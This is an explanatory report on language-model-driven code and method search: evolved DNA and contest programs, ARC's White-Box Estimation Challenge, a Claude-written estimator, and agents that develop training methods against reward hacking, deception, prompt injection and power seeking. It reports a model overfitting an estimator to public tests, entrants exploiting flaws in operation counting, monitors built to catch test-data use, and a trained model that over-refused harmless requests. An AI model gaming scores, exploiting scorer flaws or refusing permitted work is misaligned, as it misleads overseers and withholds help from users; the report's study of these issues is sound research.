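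An algorithm for finding patterns in DNA shows how readable code can still depend on unexplained numbers. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, describes an agent that repeatedly rewrote a program to find the short DNA sequences that a given protein binds to. The result, DALE, was more accurate than STREME, a standard tool for the task, on a benchmark of 132 proteins (0.842 against 0.803, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and ran 11 times faster. It works in five stages, and Smith describes each of them in ordinary terms. One stage ranks candidate patterns by

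(0.7*I* + 0.3*D*) × (1 + 0.2*B*)

where *I* is the total information in the pattern and *D* is the information per useful position. *B* is a bonus for standing out from other patterns of the same width *w*. It equals *z*(*w*/10)^0.3, cut off at −1 and 1, where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the pattern's information exceeds the average.

A biologist could follow this and agree that informative patterns should rank higher. But Smith's account doesn't derive the 0.7, the 0.3, or the exponent of 0.3 on the width. These numbers presumably survived because programs containing them scored well. pscamillo's 0.9921 at least corrects a bias that someone had measured and partly traced. DALE has several constants with no such history, and a reader can't tell which of them matter or whether they would suit another kind of DNA data.

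High scores don't always carry over to new cases, either. On the contest tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs on AtCoder's private tests, which the search had never used. In nine of the 30 combinations of system and problem they had results for, the program that scored best on the public tests did worse on the private tests than the program the search had started with. Three of these lost more than 200 rating points, and the largest loss was 1,995. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, though both had improved their public scores.

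Smith saw a similar reversal within a single run. As the score used in the search kept rising, accuracy on separate data rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699. Constants fitted too closely to the search's tests or changes to the algorithm could cause drops like these. In either case, the later program may look as sensible to a reader as the earlier one.

### Why evolved code looks familiar

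Language models tend to write programs in a few familiar shapes, even when no score rewards them for it. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied this without selection, so they kept every valid change a language model made. The programs steered an agent around a grid, using a tiny language with commands such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". The model changed a program, then changed the result, and so on for 300 steps. The main experiment ran 150 of these chains, using 50 wordings of the prompt and three starting programs.

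To measure variety, the researchers reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps the arrangement of loops and conditions but ignores details such as left or right. In 87 per cent of the chains, more than 93 per cent of the changes led to a skeleton that had already appeared. The model often kept the same skeleton or switched between a few. Random mutation from genetic programming did not settle into repeating skeletons in a comparable way.

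The model's bias toward familiar shapes may also limit bloat, since the counting argument predicts bloat only when the search is unbiased. Gurkan and colleagues had to limit the depth of the randomly mutated programs to keep them about as small as the language model's. But the programs were very simple, and the main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

Convergence probably makes code easier to read, since programmers will recognise the structures. It could also hide a better algorithm that no familiar structure can express. Asking a model to make code more readable doesn't necessarily lead to one best version. Gurkan and colleagues describe an experiment by Peitek and colleagues in which a language model repeatedly rewrote code for readability. The code changed a lot at first and then settled, but with some prompts it alternated between a few versions.

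Much of the detail in an evolved program also seems to be accidental. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had each set a new best score in their run, and had a language model write ten new programs from the prompt that had produced each one. The new programs usually ran but were almost never identical to the original, yet they typically reached about three-quarters of its score. Some lines may therefore have no significance for a reader to find.

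None of these studies measured whether people could understand the evolved code, though Vlaskin and Altmann (2026) came closer than most by reading their best programs themselves. In *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks*, they evolved programs to predict missing links in a network, such as friendships left out of a dataset. Across 580 networks, the best evolved program ranked a real missing link above an unconnected pair 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.3 per cent for existing methods.

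The winning program calculated 24 features of each pair of nodes and fed them to a standard classifier made of random decision trees. Most of the features were well known, such as the number of neighbours two nodes share, but a few seemed to be new. One of these compares how many links a node has with how many its neighbours have. A person can follow each feature, although nobody could work out the trees' final prediction by hand. During the search, the language model also proposed some nonsense, including features that linked nodes to signs of the zodiac or digits of π, but selection removed these before they reached the top programs.

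Selection didn't remove every bad idea. The best program from a run with a different language model used the difference between two nodes' ID numbers. IDs are supposed to be arbitrary labels, but in many datasets they carry information, perhaps because whoever compiled the data listed related nodes together. When Vlaskin and Altmann shuffled the IDs, this program's performance dropped sharply, while that of the other run's best program stayed the same. Meaningful names make this kind of fault easier to spot. A feature labelled as a difference between node IDs looks suspicious, whereas in a genetic programming tree it might appear only as *x*₁₇ − *x*₁₈.

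Researchers disagree about how much the evolutionary loop adds to what a language model already knows. Smith tested ten versions of his agent's loop, and seven did no better than taking the best of 15 independent attempts by the same model. On separate data, the best program from any version was within 0.002 of the best single attempt. Vlaskin and Altmann found that the loop did help, since their score fell when they chose parents at random or made every program a fresh edit of the starting one, but they tried each variation only once. Both studies agree that most of the material was familiar. Smith describes the process as sampling, selection and remixing, and Vlaskin and Altmann found mainly new combinations of known methods. If that holds more widely, an expert should recognise most parts of an evolved program, and the hard part will be understanding why that combination works.

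### Whether comments explain the code

Readers can look for that reason in comments and patch descriptions, which can help them find the idea behind a program, as the engineers in Liang and colleagues' study found. But a language model writes the comment together with the code, before anyone has run it, so the comment is a guess about what the edit will achieve. If the score rises, the search keeps both the program and its comment, whether or not the guess was right.

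For example, in the older comment on `num_restarts`, the reason for 35 restarts is to escape local minima, which are arrangements that no small change can improve. In the newer comment, the reason for 25 is to balance the number of restarts against the length of each run. Both reasons are plausible, but either would fit a range of other numbers equally well. The edit that changed 35 to 25 also changed several other settings and deleted the program's final phase, so the rise in score isn't evidence for either comment. The older comment also contains the word "increased", which only makes sense to someone who knows the value before 35.

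Smith collected unusually direct evidence on whether a model's stated reasons lead to good predictions. Before writing any code, his agent had to state a hypothesis and predict a range for the new score. Across five versions of the loop that kept this step, the score fell within the predicted range between 32 and 61 per cent of the time, depending on the version. In four of the five, most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic. The predictions didn't improve during a run, even though the agent could read about its earlier mistakes.

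A missed prediction doesn't prove that the hypothesis was wrong, because a sound idea can have a smaller effect than expected. Smith used one language model, GLM-4.7, on one problem, and stronger models may predict better. Still, a reader who trusted the agent's hypotheses would often have expected improvements that didn't occur.

The search didn't seem to need the predictions either. Runs without that step reached an average best score of 0.848, compared with 0.803 for the full procedure. With only ten runs of each, this difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that writing down predictions helped. Most of the improvement in Smith's experiments seems to have come from repeated sampling and selection, so even an orderly record of hypotheses and results may not describe what produced a good program.

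A stated reason is worth much more when someone can check it independently of the score. In the block-stacking problem, AlphaEvolve's language model derived its first solution from the conditions for balance, and readers can follow the algebra. For the Kakeya sets, Georgiev and colleagues asked another AI system, Deep Think, to derive a formula for the size of each construction and prove it. They compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In three dimensions, they also used a third system, AlphaProof, to put one of the proofs into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions, they had no exact formula to compare with the sizes, and the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to read it themselves.

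## The contest to estimate neural network behaviour from weights

Georgiev and colleagues could check the size of a Kakeya set by counting its points, but a laboratory has no similar way to check how a network behaves on inputs too rare to sample. ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, which pscamillo entered, is the closest real test of searching for estimators that might help. It ran from May to October 2026 and offered more than $150,000 in prizes. Entrants could use language models without limit, and nearly all who published their methods used them.

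"White-box" means an entrant's program can read the network's weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to use such programs. As a model trains, software would detect new structure forming in it, use that structure to improve an estimate of how often the model will fail catastrophically, and adjust the model to lower the estimate. The contest covers only the starting point of this process, because its networks have random weights, as every network does before training.

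### The task and the score

Each test network has several layers of *n* neurons. Its input *h*₀ is a list of *n* independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and layer *ℓ* computes

*h*ₗ = ReLU(*W*ₗ *h*ₗ₋₁)

where *W*ₗ is an *n* × *n* matrix of random weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An entry receives the weights and must estimate the average output of every neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd, the company that ran the contest with ARC, compared these estimates with averages over a very large number of sampled inputs.

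Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons and allowed 272 billion arithmetic operations per network, enough to run each one on about 65,000 inputs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the reference averages used about 15,000 times as much computing, or roughly a billion inputs. Phase 2 used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and its budget again allowed about 65,000 runs per network.

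The score for one network, where lower is better, is

squared error × max(*f*, *C*/*B*)

where *C* is the number of operations used, *B* is the budget, and *f* is a floor that limits the reward for being cheap. The challenge page gives *f* as 0.5, next to an example from the warm-up round, but the scores that participants published in both later phases match a floor of 0.1. An entry that goes over budget on a network gets a prediction of all zeros there. The scores are tiny, so they are easiest to read in billionths. An entry with a squared error of 200 billionths that uses half its budget scores 100.

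Plain sampling has a squared error of *V*/*N* for *N* inputs, where *V* is the variance of a single run. Doubling *N* halves the error but doubles the compute, so above the floor the score is the same for any *N*. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant measured *V* at about 0.0405, which implies a score of 624 billionths. The contest's own sampler scored 647 billionths. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used that score as a baseline.

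### The matching sampling principle

ARC thinks it should be possible to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure at least as well as by sampling. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can multiply the probabilities and get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while seeing one catastrophic output would take about 10¹⁸.

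This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they held together on one input in a billion, the estimate would be a billion times too low, and three million samples would almost certainly not reveal the error. An estimator like this needs a correct account of the network's structure, though in ARC's plan an algorithm uses that account and no person has to read it.

ARC's general conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any computation with a random input, some mechanistic estimator estimates the average output at least as well as random sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, acknowledge that "mechanistic" still has only an informal definition. An automated search can't select for this property until someone can turn it into a score.

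ARC had hoped to get around this with a purely formal test. A sampler's squared error is *V* with one input, *V*/2 with two, *V*/3 with three and so on, and the sum of these errors grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite, which requires being only slightly better than sampling. AI systems could then have searched for estimators with a finite sum. After ARC had spent about a person-year on the idea, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture, which ARC verified in the proof checker Lean.

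*Quasi-Monte Carlo* methods, which run the network on evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, also often pass the test, even though they are not mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues still sometimes find the test useful as a target for AI systems. But they have no formal criterion to replace a person's judgement about whether an estimator is mechanistic, and they think the counterexample makes a simple criterion less likely. The counterexample has only slightly lowered their confidence in the matching sampling principle.

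### Cumulant propagation

ARC's own method for random networks is *cumulant propagation*. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance (or the covariance, for two neurons), the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth reflects how heavy the tails are. For a Gaussian, every cumulant after the second is zero. The method works as follows:

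1. Start with the cumulants of the input. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and everything else is 0.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights. If the neurons' outputs have means *μ* and covariance matrix *K*, the signals entering the next layer have means *Wμ* and covariance *WKW*ᵀ. Similar rules cover the higher cumulants, and all of them are exact.
3. Apply the ReLU. The output's cumulants depend on the full shape of the incoming distribution, so the method uses formulas for a nearly Gaussian one and drops all cumulants above a chosen order.
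4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and report the means at the end.

All the error, apart from rounding, comes from step 3. pscamillo's program is the second-order version, known as covariance propagation, with one extra constant. The third-order version corrects for lopsidedness. Suppose the signal entering a neuron has mean *m*, standard deviation *s* and skewness *g* (the third cumulant divided by *s*³). To first order, the correction to the neuron's average output is

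−(*g*/6) · *m* · φ(*m*/*s*)

where φ is the standard normal density. When *m* and *s* are both 1, the Gaussian formula gives an average output of 1.083, and a skewness of 0.3 lowers it by 0.012. This is the correction whose sign several contestants got wrong. According to the original census, using the right sign and the true cumulants at the last layer cut the error about tenfold.

The computation needed grows quickly with the order of the cumulant. With 1,024 neurons, the covariance matrix has about a million entries, the third cumulant a billion and the fourth a trillion. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that at any fixed depth, ARC's best algorithm needs about 1/*n* as much time as sampling for the same accuracy, once *n* is large enough. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the kind of network used in the contest.) With four hidden layers of 256 neurons,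 the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling.

Depth is the main difficulty. The census reports that the gain from ARC's third-order version fell from a factor of 46 with four layers to 1.3 with 32. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), adding higher orders helps at first but then makes the answer diverge, though ARC didn't expect this to be a serious obstacle at the contest's widths.

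Most of the best methods in Phase 1 were therefore variations on sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says that the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant propagation a better chance. This probably mattered a lot, because the census's author, the participant jamesrahenry, found that a simple analytic method and sampling performed almost equally well on networks of the Phase 1 shape, and that the analytic method stayed ahead to greater depths in wider networks.

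### Why ARC judged ideas separately

ARC encouraged entries written by language models because it wanted to learn how to use them. Part of its research now looked like improving a well-defined number, and language models were rapidly getting better at such problems. ARC said from the beginning that it wasn't sure it could draw general insights from strong entries written mainly by language models, but it thought the experiment was worth trying. The rules don't require entrants to understand their own code.

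The score alone decides the main prizes. To reduce overfitting, AIcrowd reruns each team's chosen entries on new random networks before ranking them, as it explained in the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. The census reports one case of overfitting, in which GPT-5.5 fitted an entrant's estimator to the public test networks and a second language model caught it.

ARC offers discretionary prizes for algorithmic contribution, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, for the method that most improves its understanding of how to estimate the behaviour of random networks from their weights. To qualify, an entrant must submit a write-up that explains one particular graded entry, with supporting evidence. ARC welcomes LLM-written code as long as someone can decipher it. The guidelines ask entrants to label guesswork, and ARC may skip an entry altogether if it finds dubious claims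 stated with confidence.

ARC planned to read the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries first, roughly the top ten, and to reward the one whose new mechanistic ideas improved performance most. This makes ARC less likely to reward an elegant explanation of a method that doesn't work, but a mid-ranked entry with a real insight may go unread. The contest also gives the leaders little reason to publish before it ends. One Phase 1 participant found that 864 of 1,405 graded entries beat their own, and nearly all of the 864 were undocumented.

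### An estimator that Claude wrote

*Everything we tried*, one of the most useful write-ups, came from 504aldo, a one-person team that was about tenth on the Phase 2 public leaderboard. It includes the estimator's code, a breakdown of the compute the estimator uses and a list of 25 ideas that failed. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all the code and the research log. 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit, so the search was not fully automated.

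The starting point was ARC's covariance propagation, with a score of 393 billionths. The final version scored 5.40, which is 73 times better. These are some of the steps between them, with errors and scores in billionths:

| Main change | Squared error | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's covariance propagation | 3,930 | 2.4% (billed as 10%) | 393 |
| Third cumulants, with rearranged algebra | 44.6 | 49.9% | 22.2 |
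| A one-number-per-layer rule for the fourth cumulant | 22.6 | 49.2% | 11.1 |
| Smaller corrections and a shortcut at the last layer | 20.8 | 47.8% | 9.95 |
| Compression of older terms | 21.3 | 36.7% | 7.80 |
| Faster matrix multiplication | 21.3 | 25.3% | 5.40 |

Almost all the accuracy came from the first two changes. After that, 504aldo and Claude mainly reduced the compute needed for the same calculation. Plain sampling scores about 1,200 on these networks, so cumulant propagation performs far better on networks of this shape, as ARC had hoped.

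Much of the estimator can be derived mathematically. The method in ARC's paper stores the third cumulant as a sum of terms, one for each layer whose ReLU made the distribution less Gaussian, and carries every term forward through the later weights. On Phase 2 networks this would have used 3.7 times the budget. Claude's code combines four of the products for each term into two, which reduces the work per term and layer from about seven large matrix multiplications to four. The answers are the same up to rounding. The last-layer shortcut is also exact, because the final step needs only part of the third cumulant. The faster multiplication uses the Strassen–Winograd method, a known way to multiply matrices with fewer operations.

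The compression has weaker support. As a term passes through more layers, most of its content ends up in fewer directions. The estimator therefore compresses terms more than four layers old into 384 shared directions, and those more than seven layers old into 224. 504aldo measured this concentration and chose the numbers of directions by testing on eight networks. With 256 directions instead of 384, the error rose by 22 per cent.

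504aldo also lists every fitted constant, with its origin and usually how much it matters. This lets a reader see which ones are important, which a reader of Smith's DNA program cannot do. For example, raising all the values in the main fitted table by 10 per cent increases the error by 2.3 per cent, and lowering them by 10 per cent reduces it by 0.2 per cent, so their exact values matter very little.

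That table belongs to the rule for the fourth cumulant, which is the most mysterious part of the estimator. ARC's method summarises part of the fourth cumulant in a matrix *G*, the same size as the covariance matrix *K*. Calculating *G* in full would have used at least 95 per cent of the budget. Claude and 504aldo compared it with quantities the program already had, and found that in layer *ℓ*, for any two different neurons *i* and *j*,

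*G*ᵢⱼ ≈ *λ*ₗ *K*ᵢⱼ

with the same number *λ*ₗ for every pair. In other words, one number per layer replaces about half a million separate values. *λ*ₗ is about 0.011 in layers 4 and 5 and falls to 0.007 in layer 15. Without this part of the fourth cumulant, the squared error is 42.0 billionths. With the full matrix it is 20.4, and with the rule it is 22.3, so the rule gets about 90 per cent of the benefit at almost no cost.

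Nobody has established why the two matrices should be proportional. The code comments contain Claude's explanation, which 504aldo labels as unvalidated, as ARC asked. One clue is that the rule fails on the diagonal, where *i* and *j* are the same neuron, and applying it there too makes the error 15 times worse. Another is that when 504aldo fitted *λ*ₗ separately for each network, it varied in proportion to the ratio of the neurons' average fourth cumulant to their average variance. This suggests that the 16 fitted numbers follow a real pattern, which a theorist could try to derive.

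Another team tested the rule and got nearly the opposite result. 504aldo had reported a fit that improved with depth, but the team found that the covariances explained 99.8 per cent of the variation in the fourth-cumulant matrix at layer 1 and only 4.5 per cent at layer 15. 504aldo replied that the two teams had measured different matrices. The exchange also revealed that the write-up had mixed up the covariances before and after the ReLU. In the version the code uses, the fit is about 50 per cent at the first layer, at least 95 per cent from layer 3, and about 99 per cent in the deepest layers.

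The person who directed the project misdescribed its most surprising rule, and a stranger noticed the mistake because the description was precise enough to test. The strongest evidence for the rule is still the drop in the estimator's final error, which didn't depend on how the rule was described.

Others used the code with varying amounts of understanding. One person replied that the leaderboard had 13 exact copies under other people's names. Another participant, ranked around 80th, studied the breakdown of compute use and changed one setting for the fast matrix multiplication, which lowered the score from 5.42 to 5.23.

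The best entries were more accurate than 504aldo's and used less compute. The leader's published figures imply a score of about 2.7. 504aldo couldn't work out how the best entries achieved this, and offered only a guess from Claude, again labelled as unvalidated.

By the earlier definitions, 504aldo's estimator is readable with the help of its write-up, and partly explained. The gap in the explanation limits where people can use the estimator. The fitted table has one entry for each of 16 layers, and 504aldo advises other entrants to check a network's shape and switch to a plainer method if the shape is different. All the reported tests used random weights. Training changes the weights in ways that could break the proportionality, and without a derivation nobody can predict whether it will.

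### Lessons from Phase 1

The census is the best overview of what participants published in Phase 1. It covers 53 forum topics and more than a dozen later additions. jamesrahenry wrote it with help from a language model, and it condenses some very long reports, so its details deserve some caution.

Its clearest example of a method with the wrong explanation is running the network on a set of 66,048 directions, as several teams did, including Heraty's. The set consists of 129 bases, each with 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. The usual explanation for why this worked was that the complete set gives the exact average of any polynomial up to degree five. A participant called ely2sh found that their own version had only 128 bases and so lacked this property, but adding the missing basis improved the result by only about 0.9 per cent.

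ely2sh then proved a theorem that points to a different reason. Any two of these bases are "mutually unbiased", which means that every direction in one is equally far from lining up with every direction in the other. For networks of unlimited width, at any depth, an equally weighted set of bases has the lowest expected error exactly when every pair has this property. Together with Heraty's proof that the set is close to the best of its kind, this gives the field an unusually good explanation of a method that people were already using successfully. One disagreement remains, because a team called Puffi measured a gain of about 19 per cent from the same missing basis.

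Such designs beat plain sampling, with skye_nygaard's version scoring 155 billionths compared with the sampler's 647. But the designs are still ways of choosing inputs, and they infer nothing about behaviour from a network's structure. Several teams arrived at the same set. One entrant suggested that the language models could have steered them all towards it, so their agreement may not mean it was the natural answer.

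An entry by keenanpepper shows how useless code can survive even when the scoring penalises heavy computing. The entry, which lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, trained a neural network on 499,000 example networks to do the job of cumulant propagation. The design centred on a learned attention mechanism and took roughly 90 experiments. According to the census, keenanpepper eventually deleted the mechanism and found that the predictions changed only in the fifth significant figure. The mechanism had used 61 per cent of the computing counted in the score, and removing it would have improved the score from 1,950 billionths to 1,500 billionths.

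The contest's score includes a factor that penalises computation, somewhat as parsimony pressure penalises length. This factor penalised the computation used by the inactive part, but it couldn't show which part was inactive. Someone had to try deleting it to find out. Reading the code wouldn't have been enough, because the mechanism ran every time and looked central to the design.

Another entrant, trim_qewas, found that correct values can make a tuned estimator worse. pscamillo's program shows how this can happen. Its Gaussian calculation is about 0.8 per cent too high, and the constant 0.9921 corrects for this. Replacing the calculated average with the true one but keeping the constant would make the answer 0.8 per cent too low. In trim_qewas's estimator, replacing the propagated variances with the true ones made the final answer 8.5 times worse. A separate model could predict most of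 the estimator's error at each step, but correcting that error did not improve the final answer.

The census describes a tuned estimator as a balanced system of cancelling errors, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to understand one by reading it. A variable named `variance` may hold a number that works because it offsets a mistake somewhere else, and a reader who takes the name literally will misunderstand the program. Correcting one part can also make the whole estimator less accurate.

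pscamillo's constant came up again in an 82-page report by andrei_bulzan, who fitted a similar correction and got 0.9928. The census says that three teams converged on the constant, but it gives values from only two, and jamesrahenry, in *predicting a network without running*, also says two. Two separate fits make it less likely that the number is an accident of one team's code, but it still has no derivation.

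In *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, the team defended using fitted numbers, pointing out that physicists sometimes absorb complicated processes into coefficients. It did not think doing the same here was "the end of the world". Its mechanistic estimator uses a few fitted coefficients to rebuild the fourth cumulant from the way the covariances respond to change. According to the census, the estimator's error was 77 per cent lower than that of ARC's third-order method. The estimator closely resembles 504aldo's rule, but 504aldo had studied the team's work, so the two may not be independent evidence.

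The defence is reasonable for the contest, where anyone can generate more random networks, sample them and refit the coefficients. It is weaker for very rare failures, where a laboratory would have to assume that coefficients measured on easier cases still apply. Team Puffi's more mechanistic estimator scored about 1,650 billionths in Phase 1, well behind plain sampling.

For most of Phase 1, nobody could explain the two leading scores on the leaderboard, which were 0.095 and 1.5 billionths, while the best documented entries scored around 90. When AIcrowd rescored the public leaderboard at the end of the phase, both entries disappeared and almost every other score stayed the same. The census gives no technical explanation for the two scores. The new leader, at 18.5, was also undocumented, and its squared error was about a fifth of what the best sampling designs achieved.

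Participants also found flaws in the software that counts operations. One disclosed that their best public score depended on such a flaw and didn't select that entry for the final ranking. Scores could also change for entries that didn't exploit a flaw. An erratum to one *Phase 1 write-up* records that an unchanged entry's score went from 997 billionths to 1,768 billionths after a change in how the software counts operations. During Phase 2, AIcrowd said it planned to address some of the flaws that participants had reported and rescore the affected entries before teams chose their final ones.

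### The missing results

AIcrowd was still rerunning the Phase 1 entries on new networks when Phase 2 opened. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and one participant wrote on the forum that the winners were due on 15 November. By 5 December, neither phase's final ranking had appeared, nor had the winners of the algorithmic contribution prizes. The scores above therefore come from the public leaderboard or from participants' own measurements, and the final ranking could differ. The organisers have promised a report on the results that will classify the submitted methods.

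There was also no sign that ARC had said whether it learned anything from the LLM-written entries. 504aldo's rule for the fourth cumulant would be a good test of whether people can learn from them. If ARC or anyone else derives the rule, a program written by Claude will have led people to new mathematics about random networks, but otherwise the rule may remain as unexplained as 0.9921.

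## AI agents that develop interpretability and alignment methods

504aldo directed the search that Claude carried out. In two studies at Anthropic, agents looking for training methods made nearly all the decisions themselves. Other researchers have had agents improve the tools people use to look inside models, or carry out interpretability research from start to finish.

### Training methods that reduce misbehaviour

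*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce faults such as sycophancy and political bias. Chen and colleagues' study is much larger. Each search begins with four "librarian" agents, which read the literature on one kind of misbehaviour and write a shared survey of known methods. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, picks a method, writes a short paper describing it, and submits the code for approval. One monitor, also a language model, rejects code that uses test data or copies a stronger model's answers. Another compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ in any important way. After training and scoring, the agent posts its result on a forum that the other agents can read, and starts again.

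The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. On a benchmark where a perfect result is 1,

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. If the score on any benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero.

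Chen and colleagues ran the search on ten failures:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it believes is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
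| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

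The models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and for each failure the group chose a model with plenty of room to improve. The percentages therefore don't show which failures are easiest to fix in general.

On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The group also ran a more open-ended test with Petri, a tool in which a language model invents scenarios meant to provoke the misbehaviour. Conversations lasted one, three or five turns, and a judge rated the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better in almost every comparison.

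The size of the improvement varied, though. In three-turn audits for prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, although the same method had closed 82 per cent of the benchmark gap. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audit, so later benchmark gains may have added little honesty outside the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of these two failures.

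Using several benchmarks at once seems essential. When a team of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent of the gap, where the negative figure means that it made the model worse.

The methods also lowered scores for following detailed instructions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a revision of their August paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner dropped "Reliably" from the title and wrote that the methods "largely" preserve general ability. The qualifier is needed because instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the evaluator's check only catches drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

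A week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters scored ten kinds of failure together. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0, but the evaluator's stricter check rejected it because the model had started refusing too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed scored 21.6. Without that check, the search would have selected a model that looked much safer partly because it was less helpful.

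### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods. Each had published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours per idea. Together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't run their idea and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero. However, the geometric mean gives zero to any idea that fails to improve one benchmark, and someone who could see the scores might have fixed the problem quickly. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several searches,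 compared with 20 per cent for human ideas. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help either. Thirty searches that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 that began without one. The agents had read the same literature in both cases, so this doesn't mean that human ideas were useless to them.

### What two of the winning methods do

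A person can understand the winning method for reducing deception. The target model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. But it may answer "Sydney" if the user offers a tip for the answer they want to hear, or asks it to continue a document that already gives Sydney as the capital. The method collects the model's answers to plain questions and trains it to give the same answers when a prompt encourages false ones.

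On its own, this might teach the model to contradict anything the user adds, so the method includes matched pairs of examples. In one example, the text says that the capital is Sydney, and the model learns to write a short correction followed by the right answer. The other is identical except that the text says Canberra, and the model learns to continue without a correction. The agent reasoned that only the truth of the statement distinguishes the two, so the model would have to learn to respond to it. Other examples teach the model to keep obeying harmless instructions about format.

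An expert would find most of this familiar. The best human idea for reducing deception was also to train the model towards its own honest answers and to include examples where the model was pressured to give the true answer. The main difference is that the human idea focused on questions where the model had given in to pressure.

The agent's reasoning is plausible, but the agent wrote it before training, and the published results don't include a run without the matched pairs, so nobody has shown that the pairs matter. The false statements also came from fixed lists of only 50 facts, such as capitals and currencies, so the model could have learned a narrower habit than the agent intended. The model's improvement on the held-out benchmark suggests that it learned more than that, but the audit rating of 5.7 suggests that what it learned didn't fully generalize.

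There is better evidence about why the sycophancy winner works. It has three steps:

1. Find a direction in the model's internal activations that goes with agreeing with the user.
2. Push the activations away from that direction while the model runs. This is called activation steering, and it produces a less sycophantic version of the model, the teacher.
3. Train the ordinary model, without any steering, to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. This is called distillation.

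Chen and colleagues repeated the search with some of these techniques forbidden. When the agents could only fine-tune the model on example answers, their best method closed 4.5 per cent of the gap. This rose to 18.7 per cent when distillation was also allowed, and to 26.4 per cent when everything was allowed, including steering. Distillation therefore seems to provide most of the gain, and steering improves the teacher. Each figure comes from a single search, and the group didn't run the held-out benchmark or the audit on these versions.

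This partly explains the method but doesn't explain the trained model. A reader can learn that steering helps without learning what else changes when the activations move away from agreement. In the deception case, the new model might check whether a statement is true, or it might have learned to recognise the kinds of phrase people use to apply pressure. The same few pages of training code could produce either result. Chen and colleagues tested the trained models' behaviour, which can't fully settle which one occurred. Someone would have to study the new weights, and a readable training method doesn't make that much easier.

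### How far to trust the agents' papers

A monitor checks the papers against the program, which makes them more dependable than the comments in most evolved code. But the monitor can only confirm that a paper describes the code accurately, not that the stated motivation is the reason the method works.

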